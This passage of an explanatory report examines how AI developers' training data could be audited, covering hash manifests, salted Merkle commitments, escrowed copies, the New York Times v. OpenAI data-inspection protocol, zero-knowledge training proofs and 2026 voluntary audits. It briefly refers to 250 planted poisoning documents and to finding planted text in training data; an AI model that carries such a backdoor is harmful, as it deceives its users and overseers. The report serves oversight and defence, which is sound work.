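The copy has to be exact, though. If a newspaper's archive has a straight apostrophe in "the mayor's plan" and the developer's copy has a curly one, the two hashes are unrelated. The same happens if one copy ends with an extra line break, or if the developer's cleaning software removed the reporter's name but left "Share this article" at the bottom. The newspaper could hash its whole archive, find no matches and wrongly conclude that the developer hadn't used it. Similar small changes broke most of the matches in Conceptual Captions.

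A file's hash matches one in the manifest only if the two files are identical, so formatting differences can prevent a match. This probably hinders rivals less often than it hinders the people whose work was used. A rival who wants to copy the mixture can download public collections byte for byte, and if the developer used those files unchanged, all their hashes will match. A newspaper usually has only its own version of an article, which may differ from the copy in the training data. A plain list of hashes could therefore reveal a good deal to competitors while being of little use to the people whose work is in the data.

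A developer could reduce false mismatches by publishing the cleaning code, so that the newspaper could run its pages through the same software. But the newspaper would need each page as it was on the day of collection. Another option is to convert the text to lower case and remove spaces and punctuation before hashing. This would prevent a mismatch caused by the apostrophe, but not one caused by the reporter's name.

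Hashing every overlapping passage of 32 tokens would work much better, but it would require about 15 trillion hashes. At 8 bytes each, they would take up 120 TB, twice as much as the tokens themselves. Publishing the hashes without a secret key could also reveal the text. Someone who knew 31 consecutive tokens from a document could try every possible next token, perhaps 100,000 of them, and see which one produced a hash on the list. By repeating this, they could reconstruct most of the document.

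### Keys, salts and single entries

With a keyed hash, only someone who has the secret key can test a text. The key holder can check a million articles by computing a million hashes, which takes very little time. Authors have to trust the key holder, because a dishonest developer could run the test with the wrong key and report no match. Publishing a commitment to the key in advance would let an auditor detect this later. If the key leaks, anyone with a copy of the list can test texts against it, and the developer can't recall those copies. Repeated documents still have the same hash, so outsiders can count repetitions even without the key.

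Giving each document its own salt hides the repetitions, and revealing one salt exposes only one document. But separate salts make searching much harder, because looking for a million articles means hashing each one with each of the 11 billion salts, or about 10¹⁶ hashes. A developer could keep a private list of plain hashes for its own searches, but then the requester would again have to trust the result.

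Salted entries work better with a public Merkle root, which commits the developer to the whole list. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer publishes a single value before training that covers the dataset, the initial weights and a private description of the model. To open an entry later, the developer provides the document, its salt and the neighboring hashes needed to recompute the root. For a dataset of 11 billion documents, recomputing the root takes 34 neighboring hashes, or about one kilobyte.

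An auditor can learn a lot about the mixture by opening a small random sample of entries. In a sample of 1,000, the share of web pages will usually be within about three percentage points of their true share of all documents. But a source that supplied one document in 100,000 has only a 1% chance of appearing in that sample.

A developer can prove that a document is on the list by opening its entry, but an author who is told that a novel isn't on the list gets no such proof. If the list contains plain hashes sorted by value, however, the developer can prove that the exact file is absent by showing the two neighboring entries that its hash would fall between. This proof would still be valid if the model had trained on a copy of the novel with one extra space.

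Finding altered copies requires the text itself. The developer could give an encrypted copy to a third party and split the key so that neither could open it alone. This keeps the mixture secret until someone has a good reason to look. The third party has to store at least 60 TB, protect it from theft, and have a legal basis for holding other people's writing and personal data. If someone asks the developer to delete a document, it has to be removed from the encrypted copy too, or the deletion is incomplete. A court or contract also has to settle in advance who can demand that the copy be opened.

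### Searching OpenAI's training data

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training on its articles, and the *Daily News* and seven sister papers followed in April 2024. The publishers told the court that the rest of the case depended on knowing which works OpenAI had used, and that only the companies had this information. OpenAI offered to let them search the data themselves. It had first agreed to let outsiders see its training data in a case brought by a group of authors, according to Futurism.

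The rules are in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024):

- Inspectors give five days' notice and work on a secured laptop at OpenAI's offices or another place it chooses. They can arrange for searches to run overnight.
- They can't bring in phones, cameras or computers, and OpenAI may watch from outside the room.
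- They can ask for their own search software, but OpenAI has to approve it and normally gets seven days to install it.
- Their notes can include file names, file sizes and numbers of matches, but no training text.
- To get a printout of an extract, they have to give its file and line numbers. OpenAI then has seven business days to supply it or object.

Only lawyers, experts and others cleared under the court's confidentiality rules can see the data. They also receive a directory of the datasets, so they could learn much of the data mixture, but they can't share it with the newspapers' staff. In March 2025 the US District Court for the Southern District of New York approved nearly identical rules for the data that Microsoft had used to train OpenAI's models further.

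In a joint letter to the judge on November 1, 2024, The New York Times and Daily News reported that their lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days searching OpenAI's training data. They said they had found millions of their works, were nowhere near finished, and had been interrupted nearly a dozen times in the first week alone. OpenAI replied in the same letter that the publishers' consultants had overwhelmed the file system with malformed searches, and that the interruptions stopped once the consultants managed the computer's resources better. It also wrote that it couldn't easily identify the content the publishers wanted.

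The publishers asked the judge to make OpenAI state which of their works it had used for each family of models from GPT-1 to GPT-4o. OpenAI objected to a related set of requests, which covered nearly 20 million works and, by its count, required almost 500 million separate answers.

The *Daily News* had also asked for "A complete listing of every data sample in the Training Datasets", which is essentially a manifest. If OpenAI had kept one for each model, with web addresses, the publishers could have identified most of the articles collected from their own websites in minutes. They would still have needed to search the text to find articles that other websites had copied. An ordering log would also have shown how often each model trained on the articles. A list of hashes alone would have been nearly useless, because the publishers' copies were unlikely to match byte for byte.

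A successful search can become less useful if its records are poor. On November 14, 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the search results on one of the two virtual machines that the publishers were using. *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* (Yadav, 2024) describes the erasure as an accident that forced the publishers to repeat weeks of work. OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the folder structure or file names, according to Dataconomy, so the publishers could no longer use the results to show where in the training data their articles had been. OpenAI responded to the publishers' complaint with its own letter, which Mealey's lists among the case documents.

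In July 2026 the publishers asked the judge to penalize OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused it of concealing for two years that it had tools to search the training data for their content. O'Brien and Noveck add that the publishers based the accusation partly on an OpenAI employee's testimony, and that the company hadn't responded when the article came out. If the accusation is true, much of the publishers' searching was unnecessary, and the size of the data was a poor excuse.

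The case was still undecided in November 2026. The publishers, by then claiming 10.8 million works, were waiting for a ruling that could decide it without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

Few authors could afford a search like this. Tobitt (2024) reports in *'Millions' of NYT and NY Daily News stories taken by OpenAI* that the *Times* had spent at least $7.6 million on the case by November 2024. By July 2026 its spending on lawsuits against AI companies, including a separate one against Perplexity, had passed $28 million. The published figures don't show the cost of the inspection separately.

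### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove to a checker that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. A developer could in principle prove that no more than 1% of its documents came from a certain kind of source, without revealing any of the documents or the exact share.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a way to do this for the pretraining of large language models:

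1. Before training, the developer publishes the value that covers the dataset, the initial weights and the description of the model.
2. The auditor picks random positions in the dataset. The developer trains for one step on the documents there, and proves that they came from those positions and that the step followed the description.
3. During the run, the developer publishes hashes of intermediate results. A device on the cluster's network also hashes the traffic between machines, so that the developer can't invent a run that never took place.
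4. The auditor picks steps to check, and the developer proves that randomly chosen numbers from each step are correct.

For claims about content, the developer commits in advance to a limit, such as the share of documents that a public classifier may flag. The proof then runs the classifier on a random sample of the hidden documents. By a standard formula, with a sample of about 69,000 documents, the chance that the true share exceeds the sample's share by more than one percentage point is at most one in a million. The required sample doesn't grow with the dataset. But 69,000 out of 11 billion documents would almost certainly include none of the 250 planted ones from the poisoning experiments, so this kind of proof is much better for limits on common material than for promises that something is absent.

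Most of the design is still on paper:

| Part | Result | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making the arithmetic exactly repeatable | Training 1.6–8.2% slower | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% slower | Estimated; an early version added 1.6–3.3% |
| All extra work during training, for a 405-billion-parameter model | About 2–10% of the training budget | Estimated |
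| Proof that a model with at least a million parameters calculated its weight changes correctly | – | Never demonstrated for ordinary floating-point arithmetic |
| First version ready for use | About 36 months | Projected in June 2026 |

The missing demonstration is the biggest risk. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to redesign the whole method if it proves impossible. The low estimates apply only to some ways of dividing a model among processors. When several GPUs in a machine share the work of each layer, the existing settings for repeatable results reduce communication speed by 64–89%. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Many of the largest models use both, so the 36-month projection looks optimistic for them.

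Checking only samples reduces the computation needed. Baker and colleagues had estimated that existing zero-knowledge methods require about 500,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose checking 4,605 randomly chosen numbers from the result of each large multiplication. If at least 1% of the numbers were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be at most about 10⁻²⁰. A developer who falsified far fewer numbers would have a better chance of escaping detection.

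Proofs for fine-tuning are further along, because fine-tuning can leave most of the weights unchanged. Akgül and colleagues report that their system proves a training step in 17 to 31 seconds when training changes only a small added set of weights. The system's manifest records sources, licenses and a quota for each source. The system can prove that the run respected the quotas while hiding which items went into each batch. This is close to ideal for a developer worried about revealing its data mixture, but nobody has shown that it works for pretraining.

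Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, consider zero-knowledge proofs too computationally intensive for large language models. In their system, a company fine-tunes a model for a customer and commits to records of the work. The customer later chooses parts of the run, and sealed hardware at the company repeats them and reports only whether the results match the records. Because the customer supplies the data, the system protects the company's weights rather than its training text. A similar arrangement could hide a developer's training text from an auditor, but both sides would have to trust the hardware.

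### Do the 2026 audits cover data records?

In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments described in *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarizes the commitments as internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) adds internal monitoring and specifies independent audits.

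Training-data records aren't among these headings, and it is unclear whether the auditors will look at them. An audit of internal controls could confirm that a company has a rule about keeping logs without anyone reading the logs. Auditors who want to find planted text or leaked test questions need to search the data itself, but because the accord is voluntary, they have little power to insist on doing so.
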